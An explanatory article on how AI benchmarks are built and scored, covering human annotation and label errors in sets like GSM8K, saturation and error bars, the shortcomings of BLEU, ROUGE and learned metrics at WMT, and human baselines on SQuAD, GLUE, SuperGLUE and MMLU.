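# Why human-annotated AI benchmarks saturate and automatic metrics fail on capable models

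## Test sets, human labels and metrics

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers run a model on the items and publish its average score, which researchers and buyers use to compare models. Most of the well-known benchmarks for language models rely on people to write the questions, supply the correct answers or judge the quality of outputs. Researchers call each of these contributions an annotation.

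Benchmarks have influenced AI research as well as measuring it. According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), the leading speech-recognition systems did poorly on a 1987 benchmark from DARPA, the US defence research agency, and their poor results helped bring on 25 years of scarce funding. The revival began in 2012, when a neural network beat its rivals on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs.

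### One item, from writer to score

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. Paid contractors wrote the problems and a worked solution for each. In one problem, Jeff and Brad split 100 dollars so that Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, and the solver has to find how much Jeff gets. The written solution divides the money into five shares of 20 dollars and gives Jeff four, for a total of 80 dollars.

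Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, then had different workers re-solve every problem. When the two answers differed, the researchers fixed or discarded the problem. The answer that remains after this check, 80, is the ground-truth label, meaning the answer treated as correct from then on. When the researchers repeated the check on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, which the researchers took as their estimate of the share with serious errors or ambiguities.

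Next, a model answers the question. Cobbe and colleagues published answers from several systems built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's language model. One set up the right equation, five shares equal to 100, but wrongly solved it as 25 dollars a share and gave Jeff 100 dollars. Another gave him 400. A third generated 100 candidate solutions, used a second model to pick the most promising one, and arrived at 80.

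A metric is the rule or program that turns an output into a score. For GSM8K, it compares the model's final number with the label, so if the label is 80, an answer of 80 gets one point and an answer of 100 or 400 gets none. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a broad comparison of models across many tasks, used the same exact-match rule. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right number through faulty reasoning, and these still count as correct because the rule ignores the working.

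The last step is to average the results over all the test problems. The dataset catalogue of TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning software, lists 1,319 GSM8K problems for testing and 7,473 for training, so a model that solves 1,187 of the test problems scores 90%. That score measures the model's skill at unseen problems only if it has not seen the test problems before. When test items or close copies of them get into a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model may be recalling answers instead of working them out.

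### When there is no single right answer

Arithmetic and multiple-choice questions are closed tasks because each has one correct answer, which a few lines of code can check. Summarizing a news article and generating a picture of a bicycle in the snow are open-ended tasks. Two good summaries may have hardly a phrase in common, and nobody could list in advance every summary that deserves full marks.

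The direct way to score such outputs is to ask people to rate them, but this is slow and has to be repeated for every new model. Researchers therefore use automatic metrics in place of human raters. Some metrics count the words that an output shares with a reference, a human-written output for the same item. Others are trained models, and since 2023 researchers have often used a judge model, an AI model that scores the outputs of other models.

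An automatic metric that stands in for human judgment needs its own test, called meta-evaluation. Researchers collect outputs from several systems, have people rate them, run the metric on the same outputs and measure how closely the two sets of scores agree. *Best Practice* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government evaluators in Europe, Asia, Africa, Australia and North America, calls for this comparison on a representative sample wherever scoring is automatic. The hard part is making the sample representative. A word-counting metric may agree well with people about clumsy summaries, because these tend to miss the important words, but that agreement is weak evidence of how it would rank ten fluent ones. Better metrics are also somewhat circular, because deciding whether two differently worded sentences mean the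 same thing takes a system that is good with language, and the best such systems are often the models under test.

The choice of metric can also change what people measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that automating grading pushes evaluators towards abilities that a machine can easily score and away from the ones they cared about.

### Saturation, stagnation and the noise ceiling

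*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) describes how closed benchmarks have tended to develop. Researchers build a test on which current models score below 50%, scores climb until they level off, often around 90 to 95%, and the field moves on to a harder one. By the start of 2025, the leading models scored about 95% on GSM8K.

People have used the term "saturated benchmark" loosely. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models are statistically indistinguishable and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark allows. If only the first condition holds, the paper calls it stagnation. For example, if the five best models all score between 38 and 40% on a 200-question exam, their scores are too close to rank them, yet most of the exam remains unsolved. The models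 may share a limitation, the questions may be faulty, or the measurement may be too noisy. A new kind of model could spread the scores out again.

Even a perfect system would usually score below 100% on a test, because some labels are wrong and some questions have no clear answer. The score it would get is called the noise ceiling. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a system that answers every question correctly scores 95%. Vendrow and colleagues found a GSM8K problem that begins with ten cattle stalls and later refers to "the twenty stalls". A school mathematics question from another benchmark asks about a curve given by equations but leaves the equations out.

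Estimates of the noise ceiling depend on how thoroughly people look for faults. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems were seriously flawed. Vendrow and colleagues give a figure of 5% in their introduction, but they found faults in 9% of a 300-problem sample: they discarded 26 problems as badly written and corrected the label on one more. Even that count is a minimum, because they inspected only the questions on which at least one of several models had disagreed with the label. The 9% also exceeds the error rate reported for the leading models on GSM8K, so those models must have matched the labels on some of the faulty items, perhaps by guessing what the writer meant or because they had seen the answers. Scores can therefore exceed the ceiling that faulty items seem to set.

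Label noise can also hide real mistakes. Once researchers assume that failures on the last 5% of a benchmark come from bad labels, few of them check those failures. Vendrow and colleagues checked, and found that most of the models they tested in January 2025 failed a simple question about someone who stirs coffee with a pen and ends up with "it" full of ink. The models answered that "it" was the pen, not the coffee.

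Akhtar and colleagues compute a saturation index from 0 to 1. Because a benchmark's true ceiling is seldom known, they use the best score so far in its place. This is practical, but it blurs their distinction between scores near the ceiling and scores that are merely close together. Five models tied at 40% are all close to the best score so far, even if the true ceiling is much higher.

Models can exceed human performance on a test without saturating it. If people average 85% on a large test and three models score 88, 92 and 96%, all three have passed the human level, but the test still ranks them, so it has not saturated. A test can also saturate when the best models tie far below what a specialist could score. Human baselines are also hard to use because the figure depends on who took the test and under what conditions, and many benchmarks don't have one.

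### How large a difference has to be

Whether two models are "statistically indistinguishable" depends on the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions on a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. Another draw would have given a somewhat different score, and the standard error is the typical size of that variation. For a test on which each answer is right or wrong, it is

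SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n )

where s is the share of correct answers and n the number of questions.

If two models score 90% and 92% on a test of 500 questions, their standard errors are 1.34 and 1.21 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 1.81 points, so the 2-point gap is about 1.1 standard errors. The usual 95% confidence level requires 1.96 standard errors, or about 3.5 points here, so these scores don't establish which model is better.

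To make a 2-point gap count, the test needs about 1,570 questions if the two scores are treated as independent:

n = (1.96 / 0.02)² × (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.92 × 0.08) ≈ 1,570

With 1,570 questions, a true difference of 2 points would pass the significance test only about half the time, because observed gaps scatter around the true one. Detecting it four times in five takes about 3,200 questions, by Miller's formula for sample size. Halving the error takes four times as many questions, because the error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions.

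If two models score around 95% on 500 questions, the gap between them must be about 2.7 points to be statistically significant, which is more than half of the 5 points left below 100%. If the noise ceiling is also near 95%, there is no room for a gap of that size.

Comparing the models item by item requires fewer questions. Wang (2025) explains why in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* with an exam analogy. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's may have been easier, but a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap if both take the same exam. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, contribute nothing to the gap. In the example above, two models with unrelated errors would be expected to differ on about 82 of the 500 questions. Real models tend to miss the same questions, so they differ on fewer. If these two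 differed on only 20, with the better model right on 15 and the weaker one right on 5, the same 2-point gap would be 2.2 standard errors, which is statistically significant.

How much this reduces the number of questions needed varies with the pair of models. Wang measured the effect across many benchmarks and model pairs and found that, as a rule of thumb, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score. That roughly halves the number of questions, to around 800 in the example. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 items, Wang calculates that two mid-scoring models need a gap of 11 points to be told apart when their scores are compared separately, and 8 when they are paired. Pairing the scores and averaging several answers to each question reduces the gap to between 2 and 4 points.

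The simple formula can also give too small a standard error, because it assumes that the questions are independent, and many benchmarks ask several questions about one passage. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, and when Miller allowed for the grouping, the standard error was three times as large. Language models also choose their words partly at random. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such calculations, two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Such errors seem to be common. Messing (2026), as cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that the standard errors from typical evaluation software are 40 to 60% too small.

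The formula can also overstate the uncertainty in a score. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on all questions like them. The simple standard error is valid for accuracy on all such questions, but too wide for accuracy on the benchmark's own questions, because a fixed list involves no random sampling of questions. Most people who quote a score want to know about the model's general ability, so the wider figure is the right one for them.

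### What a test costs

Writing and labelling the items is the first expense, and many items are then discarded. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) reports that contractors wrote 2,108 problems for *GSM1k*, a set of new problems in the style of GSM8K. Of these, 1,419 remained after a second person tried to solve them, and 1,375 after a final audit. The published comparison used 1,205, chosen so that the size of the answers matched the original. These problems were for schoolchildren, whereas specialist questions need specialists both to write them and to check the answers.

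Running a model on the test costs money every time. The cost grows with the number of items, the number of attempts at each and the length of the answers, so the remedies for statistical noise all increase it. Ten answers to each GSM8K test problem come to 13,190 answers per model. Many recent models also write long reasoning before they reply, and allowing more reasoning generally raises both the score and the cost.

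Someone or something then has to grade the output. Checking whether a final number equals 80 costs almost nothing, which helps explain the appeal of closed questions. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 call for comments on draft guidance, recommends automated benchmarks particularly to organisations short of time, expertise or resources. To grade summaries or pictures, evaluators must either pay people to read or look at every output, or pay for a judge model and enough human ratings to find out whether the judge can be trusted.

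## Word-overlap and learned metrics for text, 2002 to 2025

Machine translation researchers found early on that human grading was too slow. Around 2000, a large evaluation could take months, while developers changed their programs every day and wanted results within minutes.

In *BLEU* ("bilingual evaluation understudy", 2002), Papineni, Roukos and colleagues at IBM proposed a substitute for human evaluation of machine translation. Human translators write reference translations for a test set once, and a short program can then score any system's output by the words and phrases it shares with those references.

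### How BLEU works

BLEU starts from precision, the share of the output's words that also appear in the reference. Suppose the reference is "the committee postponed the vote until next week" and a system outputs "the" eight times. Its precision would be 8/8, because "the" is in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that each word counts at most as many times as it appears in the reference. "The" appears there twice, so the clipped precision is 2/8.

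Counts of single words ignore word order, so BLEU repeats the count for sequences of two, three and four words. Researchers call all such sequences n-grams. BLEU combines the four precisions by multiplying them and taking the fourth root, which gives their geometric mean. Precision alone would favour systems that write very little, since the output "vote until next week" matches the reference at every length. A brevity penalty (BP) corrects for this:

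BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

BP = 1 if c > r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c ≤ r

where pₙ is the clipped precision for sequences of n words, c the length of the output and r the length of the reference. For the four-word output, c is 4 and r is 8, so the penalty is e^(−1) and the score falls from 1 to 0.37. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

The complete output "The committee put off the vote until next week" is correct, while "The committee postponed the vote until next year" gets the date wrong.

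| Length of sequence | Correct: "put off … next week" | Wrong: "postponed … next year" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 7/9 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 5/8 | 6/7 |
| 3 words | 3/7 | 5/6 |
| 4 words | 2/6 | 4/5 |
| BLEU | 51 | 84 |

The correct sentence scores far lower because "put off" breaks every sequence that crosses the middle, while the mistake in the other sentence comes at the end and breaks only one sequence of each length. A freer version, "the committee has delayed its vote to next week", shares no three-word sequence with the reference, so one of its precisions is 0, which makes its score 0.

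BLEU's designers intended it for whole test sets rather than single sentences. They pooled the counts across the set and allowed several references for each sentence, hoping that unlucky word choices would even out. In a conference abstract from the same year, Papineni (2002) treated single-word matches as a sign that the content had come across and longer matches as a sign of fluency. The IBM team scored three programs and two human translators on Chinese-to-English translation. BLEU's scores correlated at 0.99 with the ratings of English speakers who knew no Chinese and at 0.96 with those of bilingual judges.

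Chin-Yew Lin adapted the idea to summaries in *ROUGE* (2004). A summary can easily leave out something important, so ROUGE mainly measures recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the output. ROUGE-1 counts single words, and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order, with or without gaps. Later papers often report F1, which combines recall with precision. In the example above, the correct and wrong outputs both have a recall of 7/8 on ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L.

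The harm from relying on one reference depends on the task. *One Reference or Many* (Chitale, Shetye and colleagues, 2026) measured how much valid references for the same input differ in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the spread among texts drawn at random from the same task. The spread was 0.15 for translation, 0.62 for image captions and 0.92 for dialogue. A single reference is therefore a fair guide to what other good translations contain but a poor guide to other good replies in a conversation.

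### Early warnings

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) showed that very different texts can get the same BLEU score. In one example, a machine translation of 18 words and punctuation marks can be split into eight fragments without separating any word pair that matches a reference translation. Reordering the fragments therefore keeps all of those matches. There are 8! = 40,320 possible orders, and BLEU scores them about as highly as the original, though nearly all are nonsense.

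They also described two real cases in which BLEU disagreed with human judges. In a 2005 NIST evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation, the judges gave first place to an entry that BLEU placed sixth. People who knew English but no Arabic had edited the machine's output for that entry. The other case was Systran, a commercial program built on hand-written linguistic rules. Compared with the human scores, BLEU greatly underrated it relative to two statistical systems.

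In both cases, the underrated translations came from a different process than their rivals. Statistical systems learned their phrases from large collections of human translations, and some were tuned to raise BLEU, so they tended to produce wording that scored well on it. Callison-Burch and colleagues concluded that BLEU was suitable for tracking changes to one system or comparing systems of similar design, but not for comparing systems that work differently.

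### Metrics that learn

Later metrics use neural networks to compare meaning instead of wording. *A Survey of Automatic Evaluation Methods on Text, Visual and Speech Generations* (Lan, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes metrics that compare texts by their embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) from metrics that learn from graded texts.

The best-known metric of the embedding kind is BERTScore, which Zhang, Kishore and colleagues published in 2020. It uses BERT, a language model from Google that turns every word of a sentence into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers that depends on the surrounding words. Words that people use in similar ways get similar vectors. BERTScore measures the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way. It pairs each word with its closest counterpart in the other text:

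R = average, over the words of the reference, of the best similarity to any word of the output

P = average, over the words of the output, of the best similarity to any word of the reference

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In the committee example, suppose that seven of the eight reference words match words in the correct output perfectly, and that "postponed" matches "put" with a similarity of 0.8. Recall is then 7.8/8, or 0.975, compared with 0.875 for exact matching. But "week" and "year" also occur in similar contexts, so the wrong output's score rises in much the same way.

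BLEURT and COMET, both from 2020, are trained on human ratings, most of which came from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation. Research groups submit translations of the same texts to WMT, and the organisers have people score them. The organisers also run a parallel contest, the metrics task, to test how well automatic metrics reproduce the human scores.

Sellam, Das and Parikh trained BLEURT in two stages. They first made millions of sentence pairs by altering sentences from Wikipedia, for example by dropping words or by translating a sentence into another language and back. They trained a version of BERT to predict several automatic signals about each pair, including BLEU and BERTScore, and then trained it further on WMT ratings, which are far fewer. COMET, by Rei, Stewart and colleagues, also uses the source sentence. It turns the source, the translation and the reference into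 one vector each, compares the vectors, and learns to predict the score a person gave. Because it uses the source, it can in principle credit a correct translation that differs from the reference.

### What happened as systems improved

Researchers usually judged a metric by correlating its scores for whole systems with human scores. A single weak system can make that correlation misleadingly high. Suppose people score four strong systems at 80, 81, 82 and 83 and a weak one at 50, while a metric gives them 33, 32, 31, 30 and 15. The metric ranks the four strong systems in exactly the wrong order, with a correlation of −1, yet the correlation over all five is 0.97.

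Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, found milder versions of this in data from the 2019 metrics task. Some high correlations depended on one or two systems that were much worse than the others, and removing those outliers lowered them. The 0.99 correlation in the original BLEU study had a similar weakness, because it came from five entries, including two human translators well ahead of the programs. Mathur and colleagues recommended replacing BLEU with metrics such as chrF, which counts sequences of characters, and YiSi-1, which compares word vectors.

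The human ratings turned out to be unreliable too. Many of WMT's raters were crowd workers who gave each translation an overall score. In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had professional translators reassess leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from WMT 2020. The professionals read each passage in the context of its document and marked each error's location, type and severity. In the usual scheme, a minor error adds 1 point to the penalty and a major error adds 5. If the Italian for "We don't speak Italian" is translated as "I don't speak Spanish", a translator might mark "Spanish" as a major error and "I" as a minor one, for a penalty of 6.

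The professionals ranked the systems quite differently from the crowd workers and clearly preferred human translations to machine translations. Metrics based on word vectors agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did. Even a metric trained on crowd ratings can do this, because individual raters' mistakes partly cancel out over many thousands of examples, whereas nothing offsets the mistakes in a single crowd worker's score. The metrics task began using professional error marking for some language pairs in 2021.

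Automatic metrics failed most clearly on summaries with GPT-3. *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared GPT-3, which was given only an instruction to summarize, with models trained on news articles and their published summaries. On standard CNN test data, GPT-3 scored about seven ROUGE-L points below BRIO, a leading specialized model, but people who compared summaries of recent CNN articles chose GPT-3's as the best more often than BRIO's. BRIO had learned to imitate the style of CNN's own summaries, which raised its ROUGE score because those summaries were also the references. Metrics that used no reference also failed to predict which summaries people preferred.

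Chitale and colleagues found a similar disagreement with a newer model. They compared four versions of a language model that writes peer reviews of research papers, and 30 machine-learning researchers ranked the results by how well they covered the human reviewers' points. A version trained on merged reviews ranked best, averaging 1.70 out of 4, while the others averaged 2.51 or worse. But its ROUGE-1 F1 score was 40.4, below the 41.2 of the same model without extra training. Its recall was much higher, at 50 to 41. Its reviews contained more of the reviewers' wording but were also longer, and the extra text lowered their F1 score.

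### Why metrics fail on strong systems

At least three faults contribute to these failures, and data from the 2025 metrics task help to separate them (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*). The organisers used soft pairwise accuracy to measure how well each metric agreed with people about which systems were better. For every pair of systems, it compares the statistical confidence that one beats the other based on the metric's scores with the same confidence based on human scores. Perfect agreement is 1. A control metric that used only the source text, without the translations, scored 0.51.

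A machine translation's distance from a human reference indicates poor quality only while the reference is better. Once the two are equally good, a metric that counts shared words penalises differences that don't matter. In the original BLEU study, a human translator scored only 35 out of 100 against four references and 26 against two.

In 2025, WMT's judges ranked the reference translation alone at the top in several language pairs, but around the middle of the field in English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German. BLEU's agreement with people was 0.15 lower on those three pairs than on the pairs with the best references. The agreement of COMET-22, a 2022 version of COMET, was only 0.04 lower, while that of several language models that graded without a reference was higher, by up to 0.20. Some of that gain may come from the languages themselves, since the pairs with excellent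 references included Icelandic and Estonian, which language models probably know less well than Russian or Chinese.

**The metric's error is larger than the gap between the systems.** Many researchers treated a gain of 0.5 BLEU as meaningful. Lavie and colleagues calculated that a gap must reach about 0.87 points to have an 80% chance of being statistically significant in BLEU itself, and 3.0 points to have an 80% chance of matching a significant difference in human scores.

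A gap of 1.5 points may therefore be repeatable without reflecting a difference that people see. A larger test set doesn't solve this, because it reduces only the random error from the choice of sentences, not any consistent bias in the metric towards one system's style. COMET-22 has the same problem on its own scale, where the two thresholds are 0.004 and 0.017.

As systems converge, more of the gaps between them fall below such thresholds. *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, includes scores from two newer metrics, both based on language models, for translation between English and a range of other languages. One metric puts GPT-6.1 Sol ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 by 95.2 to 95.1, while the other puts Claude ahead by 93.2 to 91.8.

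COMET-22 learned mainly from ratings collected at WMT between 2017 and 2019, when translation systems made different mistakes. In the 2025 contest, some systems wrote Serbian in the Latin alphabet when the task called for Cyrillic, or answered in standard Arabic instead of Egyptian Arabic. The organisers tested how well each metric could identify translations that a human judge had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of flagged translations that were failures. On Serbian, a second human judge reached 86% and COMET-22 reached 42%.

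Old training data can't be the whole explanation, since BLEU, which isn't trained on ratings, reached only 18%. The effect of training data is also hard to isolate, because newer metrics usually differ from older ones in design too. MetricX-25, a much larger metric trained on ratings up to 2023, matched human rankings of systems about as well as COMET-22 did.

Developers can make these faults worse by using a metric to improve their systems. Some train a translation model to raise its COMET score. Others generate many translations of a sentence and keep the one the metric scores highest, which favours translations whose faults the metric misses. Lavie and colleagues repeated their 2025 analysis without the systems that were probably tuned this way. COMET-22's agreement with people in ranking systems rose from 0.71 to 0.77, matching BLEU's, which didn't change.

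### The case for overlap metrics

Papineni's abstract calls BLEU "cheap, fast, and good", and the first two descriptions still hold. BLEU needs no neural network and no payment to a model provider, and an ordinary computer scores a test set in seconds. The same output, reference and settings also give the same score years later, whereas a company can change or withdraw a language model used for grading. The settings matter because they determine how a program splits text into words. The WMT organisers publish theirs, and they use different word-splitting tools for Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

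How useful BLEU is depends on the size of the score difference. A ten-point drop after a software change very probably means that something has broken, and a developer doesn't need a translator to confirm it. The 3-point threshold is useful for the same reason, although Lavie and colleagues warn against using it in place of significance tests or human evaluation. The threshold is also an average over 14 language pairs, so it may be wrong for any one of them.

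Overlap metrics are least reliable for judging small improvements over strong systems, and many papers in a mature field claim improvements of this kind. Reproducing a score exactly doesn't help, because it also reproduces the metric's bias.

### The WMT results of 2025 and 2026

Trained metrics had led the contest for several years, but the simple ones did unexpectedly well in 2025. The table shows agreement with human scores, averaged over the 14 language pairs that had references. The right-hand column shows how well each metric ranked different translations of the same passage, which is a separate measure from soft pairwise accuracy.

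| Metric | How it works | Ranking systems | Ranking translations of one passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | prompted language model | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 | compares word vectors | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | counts shared character sequences | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | counts shared word sequences | 0.770 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | trained on human ratings | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Control | looks at the output alone | 0.572 | 0.494 |

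Prompted language models were the best at telling which of two systems was better, but poor at judging single passages. On single passages, GPT-4.1 did no better than a control metric that was given only the output, without the source or the reference, and scored it on whether it looked like a good translation. Even the best metrics in the right-hand column scored only about 0.06 above that control.

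Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why the simple metrics did so well. They had chosen harder texts than in earlier years, used longer and therefore fewer passages, and expanded from 3 language pairs to 16. COMET did poorly partly because systems had been tuned to it. The organisers also tried a different measure of agreement between systems, which produced nearly the same ranking of metrics.

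*Hy-MT3* reproduces the 2026 results for eight language pairs. Gemini 3.6 Flash, a Google language model prompted to grade translations, had the best official overall score, 0.830. ChrF, which counts shared characters, reached 0.746 and COMET-22 reached 0.736. XCOMET-XXL, a much larger trained metric that also marks errors, got only 0.681. Most of the language model's lead over chrF came from judging single passages, where it scored 0.736 and chrF scored 0.601. ChrF was not far behind on ranking whole systems, with 0.890 against 0.924.

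The 2025 and 2026 scores are not directly comparable, because the organisers changed both the measure for single passages and the references. Gemini's 0.736 is a correlation with the size of the differences between human scores, whereas the earlier measure was the share of correctly ordered pairs. According to the task description, WMT26 (2026), the new references came from people correcting machine translations or from synthetic generation and selection, whereas in 2025 professional translators had worked from scratch. A corrected machine translation keeps much of the original system's wording, which could favour that system in any metric that counts shared words.

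WMT26 also added a task closer to what a publisher needs, in which a metric must detect whether a passage contains any error. A metric with a good average correlation may still fail at this, because it can rank bad and mediocre translations correctly but miss a single wrong date in an otherwise excellent text.

### Metrics compared with human raters

Whether metrics now match human raters depends on the rater and the task. In the 2025 search for disastrous translations, the second human judge beat every metric on the three languages where translation systems had often used the wrong language, dialect or script. For Bhojpuri, an Indian language, the human scored 78% and the best metric 67%. On Icelandic and Russian, where wrong-language output was less of a problem, some metrics did slightly better than the human. GPT-4.1 scored 54% on Icelandic, against the human's 46%.

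*Hy-MT3* compares human and automatic scoring more directly, for Chinese and English. Ten professional annotators scored 651 translations, three for each of 217 source texts. Tencent's own metric, TransRubric, which has language models list a translation's errors and then score it, rated the same translations ten times. On a 100-point scale, the annotators' scores for a translation typically varied by 15.6 points, and the metric's by 3.3.

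That makes the metric more consistent, but not necessarily more accurate. The researchers also checked how often each rater preferred the same translation as a standard set by translation experts. TransRubric did so 59.9% of the time, beating seven of the ten annotators and the annotator average of 54.7%. Guessing would give about 50% if there were no ties, so neither the metric nor the annotators did well. Three annotators scored higher than TransRubric, the best at 61.3%, but with 651 pairs each rater's standard error is about 1.9 points, too large to separate them from the metric. The experts had built the standard by revising the annotators' scores, which may have favoured the annotators.

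Smaller models can also do this work. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, used openly available language models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). When ranking systems, these models agreed with human judgments better than older neural metrics did, and better than human annotators agreed with each other. A metric can exceed the agreement between annotators even if it has a bias that neither of them shares. Two annotators who each make random mistakes will often disagree, so a metric that makes few random mistakes can agree with both of them more often than they agree with each other.

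The WMT organisers still base their official ranking of translation systems on human evaluation, which they consider more reliable than automatic scoring. They published an automatic ranking of the 2025 systems before the human scores were ready, and *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that it may favour systems that use a metric to choose among their own translations. The organisers had also used automatic scores to choose which systems people would evaluate, and their selection included the systems that wrote in the wrong language or script.

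## Language-understanding test sets from GLUE to MMLU, 2018 to 2024

Closed questions are easier to grade than free text. From 2016, researchers used them to build a series of English test sets and published human scores for comparison. Models passed the human scores on SQuAD, GLUE and SuperGLUE within two years of each test's release.

### SQuAD and its moving human score

The Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD) is a reading test with 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) $9 an hour to write up to five questions about a paragraph and highlight the answer to each. The researchers disabled copying and pasting because a question that repeats the paragraph's wording gives away where the answer is.

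Exact match gives credit only when an answer has the same words as a reference answer, while F1 gives partial credit for shared words. Suppose the reference is "movement of the monsoon trough" and the answer is "monsoon trough". Exact match gives 0. F1 ignores "the" and compares the remaining words. Both words of the answer are in the reference, so precision is 1, but the answer contains only two of the reference's four remaining words, so recall is 0.5. The F1 score is 0.67.

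To estimate human performance, the researchers had at least two more workers answer each test question. They treated the second answer as the human attempt and the others as references. People scored 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1. Most mismatches were like the monsoon example, so the 77% is a poor measure of how often people misread a paragraph. A model trained on tens of thousands of these answers can learn how much of a phrase workers usually highlight, which a single worker can't know.

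Human scores on SQuAD varied with the method used to measure them. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) lists a human exact-match score of 82.3% and an F1 of 91.2% for SQuAD 1.1, a revised version. *NewsQA* (2016), which introduced a rival reading test, used its own method and reported a human F1 of only 80.7% on SQuAD. The best published model at the time had an F1 of 77.8%, about 3 points below that score but about 13 below the 90.5% that *NewsQA* attributed to SQuAD's creators. In January 2018, about 19 months after SQuAD's release, systems from Microsoft and Alibaba passed the human exact-match score of 82.3%.

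### GLUE and SuperGLUE

A system could do well on SQuAD but poorly on other tasks. *GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018) therefore combined nine existing datasets into one benchmark. The tasks include judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether a film review is positive and whether two questions mean the same thing. A model's GLUE score is its average across the nine datasets.

GLUE had no overall human score for its first year. Nangia and Bowman (2019) supplied one in *Human vs. Muppet* by sampling up to 500 test items per task and taking the majority answer of five crowdworkers on each. The workers, who had practised on 20 examples, averaged 87.1, against 83.9 for the best model on 24 May 2019. By early July, about six weeks after the human score appeared, a model had reached 88.4. This was nearly 15 months after GLUE's release, not within a year as people often say.

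As Nangia and Bowman said, their estimate of human performance was conservative. On the task of matching questions from Quora, the workers' F1 was 59.5%, more than 12 points below BERT's. BERT's advantage came partly from practice at the labelling conventions. It had trained on 364,000 labelled pairs, and the researchers themselves couldn't work out simple instructions that reproduced the labels. On the items where all five workers agreed, the human average rose to 93.7 and BERT's only to 83.5. When BERT trained on at most 500 examples per task, its average on the full test fell from 80.5 to 68.5.

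For *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) looked for tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but models at the time could not. They received about 30 proposals and dropped many because BERT already did too well on them. They kept eight tasks, including two from GLUE. In one new task, a model reads that someone's body cast a shadow over the grass and has to choose whether the cause was the sun rising or the grass being cut. Humans averaged 89.8 and the best BERT system scored 71.5, a gap the researchers expected to be hard to close. Microsoft's DeBERTa closed it in January 2021, about 20 months later.

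*What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined how the human scores were produced. The SuperGLUE human score combines results from studies that used different methods. Participants' pay ranged from $3.60 an hour on one task to $23.75 on others. Models answered every test item, while on most tasks people answered only a sample, often of 100 items. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, people scored 89.0% on 100 items, and the best of the leading models scored 92.4% on all 3,245. The standard error of the human score is 3.1 points, so the model's 3.4-point lead could easily be due to chance.

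Some human answers were also marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. One BoolQ passage describes shower gel as a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo. The question is whether it is bad to wash your hair with shower gel, and the labelled answer is yes.

### MMLU from 2020 to saturation

MMLU covers school, university and professional subjects. For *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) had students collect 15,908 four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, such as practice papers for the US medical licensing exam. The prompt contains up to five solved examples followed by a new question, and the model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it assigns the highest probability.

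Random guessing scores 25% on MMLU, and three of the four sizes of GPT-3 scored about the same. The largest averaged 43.9%, ranging from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. UnifiedQA, a smaller model trained on other question sets, had the best score in the MMLU paper, 48.9%.

Crowdworkers scored 34.5% on MMLU. The usually quoted human level, 89.8%, is an estimate. Hendrycks and colleagues used 95th-percentile scores from the original exams, such as 87% on the medical one, and made educated guesses where they had no data. The estimate therefore represents a team with a strong specialist in every subject.

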